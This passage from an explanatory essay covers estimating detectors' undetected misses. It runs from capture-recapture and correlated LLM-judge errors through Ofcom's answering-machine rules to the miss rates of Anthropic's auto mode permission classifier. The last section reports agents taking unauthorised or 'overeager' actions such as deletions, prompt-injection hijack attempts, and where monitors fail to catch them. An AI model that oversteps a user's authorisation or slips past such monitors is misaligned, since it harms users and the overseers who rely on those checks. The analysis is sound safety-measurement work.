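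Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 for combining the judgements of several observers. It starts with a rough guess at each true answer, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each observer's error rates from those answers, revises the answers to give more weight to reliable observers, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

All of these methods assume that the detectors' errors are independent once the true class is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) observes that later refinements usually keep some form of this assumption and proposes modelling the dependence between judges directly. Without such a change, the model counts positives that every detector misses as harmless, because they look the same as harmless cases.

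A simpler method uses only how often detectors agree. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors are independent,

agreement = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂.

Three detectors give three such equations, which is enough to find all three error rates. If each pair agrees on 82% of cases, the equations give each detector an error rate of 10%. But suppose each detector is wrong on 10% of cases, and all three are wrong together on 6% of cases. Each pair then agrees on about 92% of cases, and the equations give an error rate of 4%, which leaves out the shared errors.

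Overall agreement is even less informative when positives are rare. Three detectors that never flag anything agree on every case, so their estimated error rate is 0%. If one case in a thousand is positive, their real error rate is only 0.1%, but they miss every positive.

A model can allow for easy and hard positives by giving each kind its own catch rates. For capture-recapture, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the observed data can determine such a model only if there are at least twice as many detectors as kinds of positive. Two kinds therefore require at least four detectors, and three require six. Even then, they say, it isn't clear what the model assumes about the cases that all the detectors missed.

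### Shared errors among language models

Detectors built on models from different companies may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

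A detector can miss a positive in only one way, whereas models taking a multiple-choice test can choose different wrong answers. The important question for detectors is therefore whether they miss the same positives. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of overlap among nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

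Kohli calculates that the nine models were worth about two independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when given the correct answers. Some of the shared errors may be debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but that disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap.

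Stronger models share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 1 means identical errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

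Correlation this strong would make a capture-recapture estimate of misses far too low. Suppose two detectors each miss 80 of 1,000 positives, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses. Both would miss about 48 of the same positives, but the formula would give about 1. Each detector's estimated miss rate would be 3.5% instead of 8%.

A weaker but less similar model may be a better second detector. The average correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. The small models were much less accurate, but capture-recapture only requires that the second detector's misses be unrelated to the classifier's. A less accurate detector raises more false alarms for reviewers to check. These figures come from comparisons of responses, so correlations among missed positives could differ.

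### Ocean waves that every model missed

In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) show that training the same model again adds little. They worked on a service that searches satellite radar images for internal solitary waves, large waves that travel below the ocean's surface. They trained five copies of their best model, differing only in their random starting point, and tested them on 865 confirmed positives.

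With the threshold set for 80% recall, each copy misses about 173 of these images. If the misses were independent, we would expect all five copies to share fewer than one miss, but they shared 106. An operator who used two of the copies as separate detectors would find a large overlap in their detections and wrongly conclude that few waves remained.

Using different models helped but didn't solve the problem. Every model family the researchers tried, under every training method, missed the same 34 images, even when they varied the threshold to give anywhere from 70% to 85% recall.

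The service photographs the same places every 12 days and periodically reprocesses its archive, so it has more chances to find waves it missed by chance. Pinelo and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with waves that the models systematically miss. They also treat 34 as a minimum. The 865 positives came from images that experts had reviewed, and experts mostly review images that a model has scored highly. Waves that no model scored highly are therefore probably underrepresented.

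### Useless for moderation, standard in epidemiology

Agarwal and colleagues considered using capture-recapture to estimate content moderation errors from the overlap between those found by audits and those found through appeals. They concluded that the result would be "unstable to the point of uselessness". An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to attract an appeal, and the chance of detection varies widely from one error to another.

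Epidemiologists face similar problems but use the method anyway. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that a surveillance system misses an unknown share of cases, and that this is one of the main reasons for interest in the method. The alternative is often to report only the known cases, as if there were no others, so even a biased estimate can help. In the tester study, people and auto mode together caught 943 dangerous commands, and the formula estimates a total of 978. That is closer to the true total of 1,053, but it accounts for only 35 of the 110 commands that both missed.

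An underestimate is more harmful when someone uses it as evidence of safety. A health agency can use a minimum estimate to show that a disease is more common than reported, but a platform can't use one to show that it misses very little.

Biologists can also do more about dependence, because they can trap the same population repeatedly and see whether animals learn to seek or avoid the traps. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* describes this as an advantage of samples taken in sequence over lists collected at the same time. Running a classifier again provides no new information if it always gives the same answer to the same case.

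Even a carefully designed second count can miss the same people as the first. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the US Census Bureau checks its census with a separate household survey and a form of capture-recapture called dual-system estimation. According to PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*, this method found that the 2020 census had undercounted children under five by 2.8%. Demographic analysis, which estimates the population largely from records such as births and deaths, put the undercount at 5.4%. The two methods cover slightly different populations and each has its own errors, but we would expect the dual-system figure to be lower if families who leave a young child off one form also tend to leave the child off the other.

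Choosing the second list at random is the most reliable way to make it independent of the first. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) adds a small random sample to an existing voluntary testing programme and corrects for errors in the tests. Each case is equally likely to be sampled, however hard it is to detect and whether or not the programme already finds it.

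For a classifier, this amounts to a random audit, with the same high cost when positives are rare.

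## Answering machine detection on telephone calls

A random audit has to check many cases when positives are rare, but people answer a large share of the calls that call centres make. Call centres could therefore learn a lot about how many people their software hangs up on by listening to a few hundred recordings of the calls it cut off. From 2008, the regulator Ofcom required them to estimate that number. A year later, consultants found that few had done more than limited testing.

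As before, a positive is a live person, a flagged call is one connected to an agent, and a missed case is a person whom the equipment classifies as a machine and disconnects.

### A cap on calls nobody records

A predictive dialler sometimes reaches more people than there are free agents, and it drops the calls that no agent can take. Ofcom calls these abandoned calls, or silent calls if the person hears nothing. From 2006, its guidelines limited abandoned calls to 3% of the calls people answered over any 24 hours. A manager can watch this rate and slow the dialling because the dialler can count the calls it drops for lack of an agent, but the dialler can't count the people it mistakes for answering machines.

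Ofcom's *Revised statement of policy on the persistent misuse of an electronic communications network or service* (2008) counted a call as abandoned if the detector mistook a person for an answering machine and hung up. Call centres had to include "a reasoned estimate" of the number of these calls in their abandoned call totals.

Ofcom had first suggested that call centres could assume that one in five calls classified as machines was really a person. In its worked example of 1,000 calls, 400 are live, and the dialler abandons 2% of these, or 8. Another 200 don't connect, and the equipment classifies the remaining 400 as machines. If 20% of those 400 are people, the call centre has abandoned 88 of 480 live calls, or 18.33%. If 3% are people, it has abandoned 20 of 412, or 4.85%. To stay within the cap, it could mistake no more than 4 people for machines, an error of 1%.

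Call centres objected that the error rate varies with the people they call and how far a campaign has progressed. Ofcom dropped the default figure and let each operator either test its equipment or provide an estimate supported by evidence. It conceded that operators would find it "very difficult" to use the technology within the cap until accuracy improved. Ofcom considered this proportionate, given the anxiety that silent calls cause, and hoped it would encourage manufacturers to improve the technology.

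An audit could show that the error is no more than about 1%. By the rule of three, about 300 recordings would be enough if none had a person on it. The running example needed tens of thousands of clean checks because it had almost 2,000 unflagged cases for every positive caught, whereas here there is about one.

### Two seconds to decide

According to Verint Consulting, the equipment can combine several tests with the pause test described earlier. Answering machines on landlines usually pick up after 15 to 20 seconds, so a faster answer suggests a person. This test shouldn't cause any misses, because the equipment uses it only to send calls to agents. For the pause test, the equipment measures the energy on the line over short intervals. It may also compare the sound with the standard greetings that phone networks use, or detect the hiss and click of a tape. The beep usually comes too late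 to help, because it follows the greeting.

These tests can misclassify a person as a machine if the person answers with a long greeting or is standing on a noisy railway platform. People in the industry told the consultants that errors are more likely with older people, who tend to start speaking later and speak for longer, but disagreed about whether mobile phones make detection easier or harder.

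Ofcom also required a recorded message on abandoned calls within two seconds of pickup, so the equipment had to reach a decision by then. Most of the people Verint Consulting asked said accurate detection takes three to four seconds. With less time, a call centre could classify the same number of calls as machines on weaker evidence and cut off more people, or it could classify only the clear cases and send more machines to its agents. At one operation, the share of machines the equipment caught fell from 65% to about a third. At another, it was about 5%.

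The second choice costs money. Efficient detection gives each agent about eight more minutes of conversation an hour if machines answer half of all calls, but only about one more minute if machines answer a fifth. Some debt collectors said that working without detection raised their costs by up to a third. A call centre that cut off more people, by contrast, saw no change in its records.

In October 2009 Ofcom relaxed the two-second limit by counting from when the person starts to speak. Ofcom's *Tackling abandoned and silent calls* (2010) says stakeholders reported better accuracy and fewer people cut off as a result, but it gives no measurements.

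### Five ways to estimate the error

Ofcom commissioned the 2009 study to find out how reliable the equipment was and how a call centre could estimate its errors. Verint Consulting described the error as "a mistake that by its nature goes undetected". The consultants thought this had encouraged the industry to ignore the problem. They ranked five practical tests, from best to worst:

1. Record every call and listen to a sample of those the equipment classified as machines.
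2. Split the calls at random between two teams, one with detection on and one with it off.
3. Pass calls classified as machines to agents instead of disconnecting them.
4. Use the live system to call numbers where a known person or machine will answer.
5. Make similar calls in a laboratory.

The first method is a random audit of unflagged cases. Most call centres couldn't do this, because their recorders started only when an agent joined the call. Recording every call from the first ring needs more equipment, and listening to the recordings is slow. But an audit counts the misses directly, apart from human error and a few unclear recordings.

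Passing calls to agents also tests the equipment's actual decisions, but it can affect the result because a person who hears silence while waiting for an agent may hang up, leaving the agent with a dead line. Suppose agents take 100 calls that the equipment classified as machines, and hear 85 machines, 5 people and 10 dead lines. If the analyst leaves out the dead lines, the share of people is 5 / 90, or 5.6%. But answering machines rarely hang up on a silent caller, so most of the dead lines were probably people, and the true share could be as high as 15%.

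Staged and laboratory calls are planted cases, and a fixed set of them can't reproduce the noise, greetings and phones of a real campaign. Some also test for the wrong error. One operator set up and called a wide variety of answering machines, and reported that its equipment identified all but one. Calls to machines can show how often the equipment mistakes a machine for a person, but not how often it mistakes a person for a machine and hangs up.

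Most or all of the manufacturers' accuracy claims came from tests like these. The claims implied that the equipment mistook between 0.1% and 10% of people for machines. Verint Consulting advised against relying on such figures until someone had shown that they matched results from live calls. More than half of the manufacturers it spoke to said they couldn't guarantee that their equipment would keep a call centre within the 3% cap. One said that 26 of its 30 British installations had switched detection off.

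The consultants also considered having software re-examine every call classified as a machine, with more time for the analysis. They rejected the idea because the second check would use the same technology and would probably make similar mistakes. It might find some of the misses, but the resulting estimate of the miss rate would be unreliable. Any misses that a person then confirmed would still give a lower bound on that rate.

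Ofcom adopted the first three methods in the same order in 2010 and refused to accept a manufacturer's claim as the only basis for an estimate. It also approved a method proposed by industry, in which a tester calls a number back within a few minutes of the equipment classifying the call as answered by a machine, and asks anyone who answers whether they picked up the first time. This method could miss some errors, because a person who has just had a silent call may let the machine answer the next one.

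Another proposal was to play a short message on every call classified as a machine, inviting the listener to press 1 for an agent. Anyone who presses 1 was misclassified, but Ofcom pointed out that some people will hang up instead. Like user reports, this method therefore gives only a minimum count of the people mistaken for machines.

### Comparing calls with detection on and off

Switching detection off sends every answered call to an agent, if one is free, so the call centre learns how often machines really answer its calls. Verint Consulting chose this as the default method for its own tests. It divided a calling list at random between two teams that worked the same hours, so machines should answer about the same share of each team's calls.

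At site 1, agents working without detection reported machines on 27.6% of calls. With detection on, the equipment classified 10.3% of calls as machines, and agents heard machines on another 18.7%, which makes 29.0%. In every 1,000 calls, the team with detection on therefore recorded 290 machines, compared with 276 for the other team. If the true number was 276 for both, the extra 14 were people. They were among the 103 calls that the equipment had cut off, so about 13.5% of those calls had reached a person. As a formula,

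share of "machines" that were people = (machine rate with detection on − machine rate with it off) / share of calls the equipment classified as machines.

This method's weakness is that it relies on a small difference between two large numbers. The consultants asked for teams of at least ten agents, working for at least four hours. If each team made 2,000 calls, one would record 580 machines and the other 552. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from −1.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Dividing by 10.3% and ruling out negative shares gives a range of zero to about 41%, so equipment that never hung up on anyone could easily have produced the same result.

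Each team would have to make about 8,000 calls for the interval to exclude zero, and about 370,000 to estimate the share to within 2 percentage points. Listening to about 1,100 randomly chosen recordings would also estimate the share to within 2 points.

The study covered seven sites, with three sets of results for site 6:

| Site | Machine rate, detection off | Machine rate, detection on | Calls classified as machines by the equipment | Share of those that were people | Abandoned calls without these people | Abandoned calls with them |
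|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6% | 29.0% | 10.3% | 13.5% | 1.56% | 4.75% |
| 2 | not given | 52.0% | 52% | 0.58% | 0.63% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 8.4% | 44.6% | 1% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 14.4% | 13.2% | 20% | 1.1% | 9.28% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 28.8% | 19.9% | 45% | 4.14% | 33.2% |
| 6A | 45.0% | 44.7% | 36.4% | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 6B | 38.2% | 38.6% | 34.1% | 1.18% | 0% | 1.19% |
| 6C | 31.4% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 2.79% | 1.58% | 3.78% |
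| 7 | 24.7% | 25.7% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 2.34% | 3.6% |

The study used more than one method, and the 0.58% and the 20% must come from something other than a comparison of rates with detection on and off. Site 2 has no rate with detection off, and at site 4 the machine rate was lower with detection on, so the comparison would give a negative share.

The 0% for site 6A is misleading. The machine rate there was also slightly lower with detection on, so the formula gives −0.8%, which the table reports as zero. With 2,000 calls per team, the interval would extend up to about 8%, so the test was too small to show that the equipment made no errors.

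For sites 3 and 5, the same assumption about the number of calls would give intervals of about 22% to 69% and 32% to 58%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. A difference between the two teams or their lists could still have contributed.

Seven of the nine results were within the 3% cap when people mistaken for machines were left out, but only two were when those people were counted. Verint Consulting called its findings indicative and warned against using them to judge the market, but they suggest that an abandoned call rate was nearly meaningless if it left out these people.

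### Share of machines or share of people

The 3% cap applies to the calls that people answered, whereas the estimates in the table are shares of the calls classified as machines. In the terms used here, the cap concerns the miss rate, while the table gives the false omission rate. Verint Consulting converts one into the other as follows:

missed people = calls × share answered by machines × share of machines detected × share of detected "machines" that are people

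contribution to the abandoned call rate = missed people / (people who got through + missed people).

In the base case, a call centre makes 10,000 calls, of which machines answer 4,000 and people answer 4,000. The equipment classifies 2,800 calls as machines, equal to 70% of the machine calls. If 4% of those 2,800 are really people, it has cut off 112 people, which contributes 112 / 4,112, or 2.72%, to the rate of dropped calls. That leaves almost no room under the cap for calls dropped because no agent was free. This is the formula *p*U / (TP + *p*U) used earlier for the bounds, with different labels.

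The consultants then varied the mix of calls while keeping the 4% fixed:

| Machines answer | People answer | Machines detected | Contribution to the abandoned call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 2.72% |
| 20% | 40% | 70% | 1.38% |
| 40% | 20% | 70% | 5.30% |
| 60% | 20% | 70% | 7.75% |
| 40% | 40% | 5% | 0.20% |

They concluded that when machines answer most of the calls, detection saves the most time but is also hardest to use within the cap.

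That conclusion depends on whether the 4% would stay fixed. In its 2010 consultation, Ofcom defined the estimate as a share of answering machine calls. Several respondents objected that the error, mistaking a person for a machine, can happen only on calls that a person answers. Ofcom agreed and gave the example of equipment that mistakes every person for a machine. The number of errors then equals the number of people who answer, however many machines are on the calling list. But an estimate set at a fixed share of machine calls grows as machines are added and eventually exceeds the number of people. Ofcom therefore redefined the estimate as a share of live calls, which is the miss rate.

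The choice matters most when an operator applies one test result to other calls. Early in a campaign many people answer, and later the remaining numbers mostly reach machines. Suppose the equipment always misses 3% of people and detects 70% of machines:

| | Early in the campaign | Late in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer | 500 | 200 |
| Machines that answer | 250 | 500 |
| People missed | 15 | 6 |
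| Machines correctly detected | 175 | 350 |
| Share of detected "machines" that were people | 7.9% | 1.7% |

An operator who measured 7.9% early on and applied it to the later calls would estimate 28 missed people instead of 6, and a miss rate of about 13% instead of 3%. Converting the early result to a miss rate of 3% first would give the correct later figure.

The same reasoning weakens the consultants' conclusion about campaigns that mostly reach machines. If the equipment misses a fixed share of people, it adds that share to the abandoned call rate, regardless of how many calls reach machines. In practice the miss rate varies with who answers and how the operator has set the equipment, so Ofcom expected a new test whenever either changed materially.

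Even the study's list of manufacturers' claims mixes the two rates. One manufacturer said its equipment recognised 98% of live voices, which is a miss rate of 2%. Verint Consulting listed this as a "false positive rate" of 2%, but elsewhere it uses that term for the share of detected machines that are people. Suppose people and machines each answer 400 calls, and the equipment mistakes 2% of the people, or 8, for machines. If it detects 70% of the machines, 8 of the 288 calls it classifies as machines are people, or 2.8%. If it detects only 5% of the machines, the share is 8 of 28, or 29%.

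### Limiting the harm without knowing the rate

By 2010, Ofcom was most concerned about the repeated silent calls that people receive when the equipment keeps misclassifying their greeting. Of the complaints that mentioned frequency, 72% came from people getting two or more silent calls a day from the same company. Ofcom estimated that repeat silent calls affected 2 million people. It also cited figures from around 2005 suggesting that the worst-affected 5% of the population received 35% of all silent calls. The miss rate can therefore be very high for some people even when the average is low.

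Ofcom's new rule took effect on February 1, 2011. Once the equipment had classified a call as answered by a machine, the caller could ring that number again on the same day only if an agent was certain to be available for anyone who answered. In effect, the caller could not use machine detection on the second call.

The rule applies to every classification, so it works without anyone knowing which ones are wrong. It limits each person to one such silent call a day from any one company, even if the equipment mistakes that person for a machine every time. As a drawback, agents have to listen to more answering machines. Some debt collectors and other callers wanted an exemption, but Ofcom refused because a person who hears silence can't tell why the company was calling.

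Switching detection off could also cause silent calls. One respondent explained that some call centres without detection let the phone ring for only 15 seconds, the minimum Ofcom allowed, so that they hung up before the network's answering service picked up at 18 to 20 seconds. Some people then answered just as the dialler hung up. A preliminary industry test found that this happened on 0.8% of live calls. The dialler recorded these calls as unanswered, so they went uncounted, just like the silent calls caused by detection errors.

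People who receive silent calls notice them but rarely know who called or why. Ofcom looked at the websites of companies that used diallers and found little or no information about silent calls. According to research that Ofcom cites, 89% of people who had received silent calls hadn't complained to anyone. Ofcom received over 6,500 complaints in 2009, which it believed were a fraction of the total. Complaints could support a lower bound on a company's misses only if someone could trace each call and rule out other causes, such as a lack of free agents.

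### TalkTalk's missing estimate

In April 2013, Ofcom fined TalkTalk, a British phone and broadband company, £750,000. The Next Web's *Ofcom fines TalkTalk $1.14m for ‘excessive’ silent and abandoned sales calls* (2013) reports that the company had made about 9,000 silent and abandoned calls, and that the two call centres involved were Teleperformance and McAlpine Marketing. Ofcom's *Notification of imposition of penalty under section 130 of the Communications Act* states that the breaches occurred between February 1 and March 21, 2011, a period that began on the day the repeat-call rule took effect.

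In its notification to TalkTalk, Ofcom listed 20 occasions on which one call centre had exceeded the 3% cap. It also found that TalkTalk had failed to provide a "robust reasoned estimate" of how many people a call centre's detection equipment had mistaken for machines. ISPreview reports that TalkTalk also broke the repeat-call rule on one day. TalkTalk told the site it had stopped using both suppliers and would recover the full penalty.

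The finding about the estimate shows how a regulator can enforce a limit on something it can't observe. The company could have tested the equipment but had no adequate evidence of its own, so Ofcom didn't have to prove how many people the equipment had cut off. This gives operators a reason to test, but it is less effective against an operator whose poor test produces a low estimate by chance, as an on/off comparison with 2,000 calls per team could.

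The repeat-call rule is easier to enforce, because the dialler's log shows whether a company rang a number again after classifying it as a machine. Ofcom also cited that rule in an earlier notification to HomeServe, a home repairs company. According to The Next Web, HomeServe had received an identical fine in April 2012.

### The rules since 2017

Ofcom's current policy, *Persistent Misuse* (2016), took effect on March 1, 2017, and removes detection errors from the abandoned call rate. If the equipment mistakes a person for an answering machine and hangs up, the call now counts as silent, not abandoned, and the rate excludes silent calls. The operator can now calculate the rate almost entirely from its own records. The only estimate it may need is how many of its abandoned calls had reached answering machines.

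The rate therefore contains no information about detection errors. In Ofcom's worked example, 392 people reach an agent and the dialler abandons about 4 others, which gives a rate of 1.00%. The rate would be the same if the equipment had also hung up on 100 people.

The policy still treats those errors as unacceptable. Silent calls are Ofcom's top enforcement priority, and it permits no level of them. Some call centres had assumed that they could lawfully abandon up to 3% of calls, but Ofcom replied that it had only ever used the figure to decide which cases to pursue, and it left any specific percentage out of the new policy. The policy also treats repeat silent calls to the same number within 72 hours as an aggravating factor if the caller hadn't guaranteed that an agent would be available.

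An operator still needs to know its miss rate, because Ofcom says it is likely to ask for evidence of the equipment's accuracy in any investigation. If the operator has no such records and there are reasonable grounds to suspect persistent misuse, Ofcom is "highly likely" to act and may consider the missing records when it sets the penalty.

Ofcom ran an enforcement programme on silent and abandoned calls from 2006 to 2023. In January 2026 it published *Refresher messaging on Silent and Abandoned Calls*, a reminder that it can still impose penalties of up to £2 million. In it, Ofcom attributes silent calls to diallers that place too many calls or disconnect too early. The reminder refers readers to the 2016 policy for details but doesn't itself mention answering machine detection.

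## AI monitors and their own misses

The operator of an AI monitor can often check saved session transcripts for misses, as a call centre can check recorded calls. But dangerous actions are much rarer than live people on a phone line, and harder to recognise. Published tests of auto mode, a well-documented example of such a monitor, gave miss rates from 5.7% to 81% in March and April 2026.

### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

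When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it reported results on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls (single actions by the agent, such as running a command) from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

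| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Seventeen percent of 52 actions is about 9, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. The synthetic set has a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but contains only one kind of artificial case. For the 10,000 ordinary calls, Anthropic gives only a false positive rate. The classifier allowed about 9,960 of them, and the published figures don't show whether any of those were dangerous.

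In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as risky but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up as permission for a specific deletion. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### How the 52 actions came to light

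Each of the 52 actions is in the set because someone objected to it, at the time or later. A dangerous action that nobody noticed is therefore missing from it, whether or not the classifier would have caught it.

Dividing 9 by 52 is the positive-unlabelled method of estimating recall from known positives. It gives the right answer only if the actions that auto mode misses are as likely to be discovered as the ones it catches. That is doubtful, because blatant actions are easier for both people and the classifier to spot. In the study with 1,053 testers, people noticed 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5.2% of those it missed.

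Weighting the 9 misses to allow for this changes the result considerably:

| Chance that a missed action comes to light, compared with a caught one | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 17% |
| Half | 30% |
| About a third, as in the tester study | 37% |
| A tenth | 68% |

Anthropic's employees may be more attentive than paid testers, and flags raised afterwards may follow a different pattern, so the 37% is only an illustration.

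The selection could also make the miss rate too high. An employee might refuse an action because it was unhelpful rather than dangerous, and the classifier would be right to allow it. If 4 of the 9 apparent misses were like this, the true rate would be 5 / 48, or 10%. Anthropic selected the cases by hand, which should have removed some of these.

Another bias probably makes the rate too low. Anthropic used this set both to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier should see. With only about nine misses, a version that happened to do well on two or three of these cases would look noticeably better than the others. A fair test of the chosen version needs fresh cases, as with an audit sample.

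### An independent benchmark

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests for routine system administration. The general aim of each request was clear, but many left unclear exactly what the agent should change. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to colleagues. For each request, the researchers had a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

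The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%. The rate varied by task:

| Task | Unauthorised actions | Never reached the classifier | Reached the classifier | Allowed by the classifier | Classifier's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
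| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 2 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 49 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Deleting code branches | 22 | 0 | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All | 142 | 51 | 91 | 64 | 70% |

The 81% miss rate covers auto mode as a whole, while the 70% covers only its classifier. Auto mode's fixed rules allow edits inside the project folder, so 51 unauthorised actions never reached the classifier. The 81% is the relevant figure for users, because it includes those misses. An engineer who wants to improve the classifier needs the 70%. It is also the closer comparison with Anthropic's 17%, since that figure describes the classifier's two stages.

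Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. The benchmark concentrates on cases where permission is unclear, which is also where Anthropic found most of the misses it examined. Suppose the classifier misses 70% of dangerous actions when permission is unclear and 5% of the rest. If permission is unclear for 18% of the dangerous actions in everyday work, the overall miss rate there is 17%, so the same classifier could produce both results.

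The false alarms support the explanation that both error rates were higher on the benchmark because its cases were harder. The classifier blocked 32% of the authorised actions it saw there, compared with 0.4% of Anthropic's ordinary calls. A more lenient classifier would have had a higher miss rate but a lower false positive rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode with a different classifier model and found that 14.8% of tasks ended in harm on one benchmark and 62.7% on another.

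The two sets also label actions differently. Anthropic's set counts an action as dangerous because someone objected to it, whereas the benchmark counts an action as unauthorised if it affects anything outside the permitted list, even if an ordinary user might never have noticed or cared. A language model applied the benchmark's rule to the 253 actions, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be wrong. Even if all 30 were harmless actions that the benchmark counted as misses, the overall miss rate would still be 85 / 112, or 76%.

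Ji and colleagues say that their rates aren't comparable with the 17% and shouldn't be applied to everyday use. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April. Neither test measured how often everyday requests leave permission unclear, which an analyst would need to know to turn these results into a miss rate for ordinary work.

### Harm in sessions that were already flagged

Anthropic published a comparison covering everyday use in August 2026. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

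Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher for manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of dangerous actions, so neither is a miss rate. Suppose 1,000 auto mode sessions were flagged and 24 contained one serious harmful action each. Auto mode would have missed half of such actions if it had blocked another 24, and 1% if it had blocked another 2,376. The percentage would be 2.4% in both cases, and it leaves out any harm in sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

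The comparison between the two modes also depends on how many sessions the systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode during those months, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison of bail judges avoided this problem because courts assigned defendants to judges at random.

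The same article reports that Gusto, a payroll company, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. It presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as in the March test, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would contain a block even if no action was dangerous.

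A test by the company Trajectory Labs also provides little evidence about the classifier. The company made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, or about 2 in 2,160. The models resisted almost every attack unaided, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The result is good for users, but a classifier with a high miss rate could have produced it too.

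### Asking a monitor to look again

Having the monitor re-examine its own decisions would be an easy way to search for misses. Auto mode's second stage already does this, but only for actions that the first stage flagged. It can therefore remove false alarms but can't recover a miss, which would require re-examining the actions that the first stage allowed. In the March test, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% because it released some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

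In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested second looks on a related task. Eight language models acted as monitors, searching for errors in 237 written solutions to difficult physics questions. AI models had written the solutions in other runs, and nobody had planted the errors. Eighty-three solutions had a wrong final answer, 24 had the right answer despite an error in the reasoning, and 130 had no error. On a first reading, the average monitor missed 38% of the flawed solutions.

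The researchers then showed each monitor its first verdict and the correct answer, and let it revise the verdict. On average, the monitors flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had originally passed, but only 18.0% of the passed solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The correct answer exposed an error in the wrong-answer solutions, but it matched the answer in the others, so the monitors had to find those errors by reading the reasoning.

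A second look can also lead a monitor to withdraw a correct flag. On solutions that reached the right answer, monitors that saw the correct answer were 19 percentage points more likely to do this than monitors that were only asked to reconsider.

These results come from only 24 right-answer solutions with errors. Most of the errors didn't affect the conclusion, and only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. Still, an agent can also make a mistake that the outcome doesn't reveal. If it completes a task using a password it had no permission to use, a reviewer can't tell from the outcome that anything went wrong, whereas if it deletes a database, the next query may fail and expose the mistake to anyone who rereads the transcript.

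New information also helped auto mode. After Apollo Research's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Having the same model reread the same material offers no comparable gain, and the satellite study found that copies of one model tend to share their misses.

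### Judges that overlook omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines another reason a search for misses may fail, using clinical notes. Some doctors use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A second model, called a judge, then compares the note with the transcript and reports problems. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed by one error, which was either a missing fact from the consultation or an added or altered statement.

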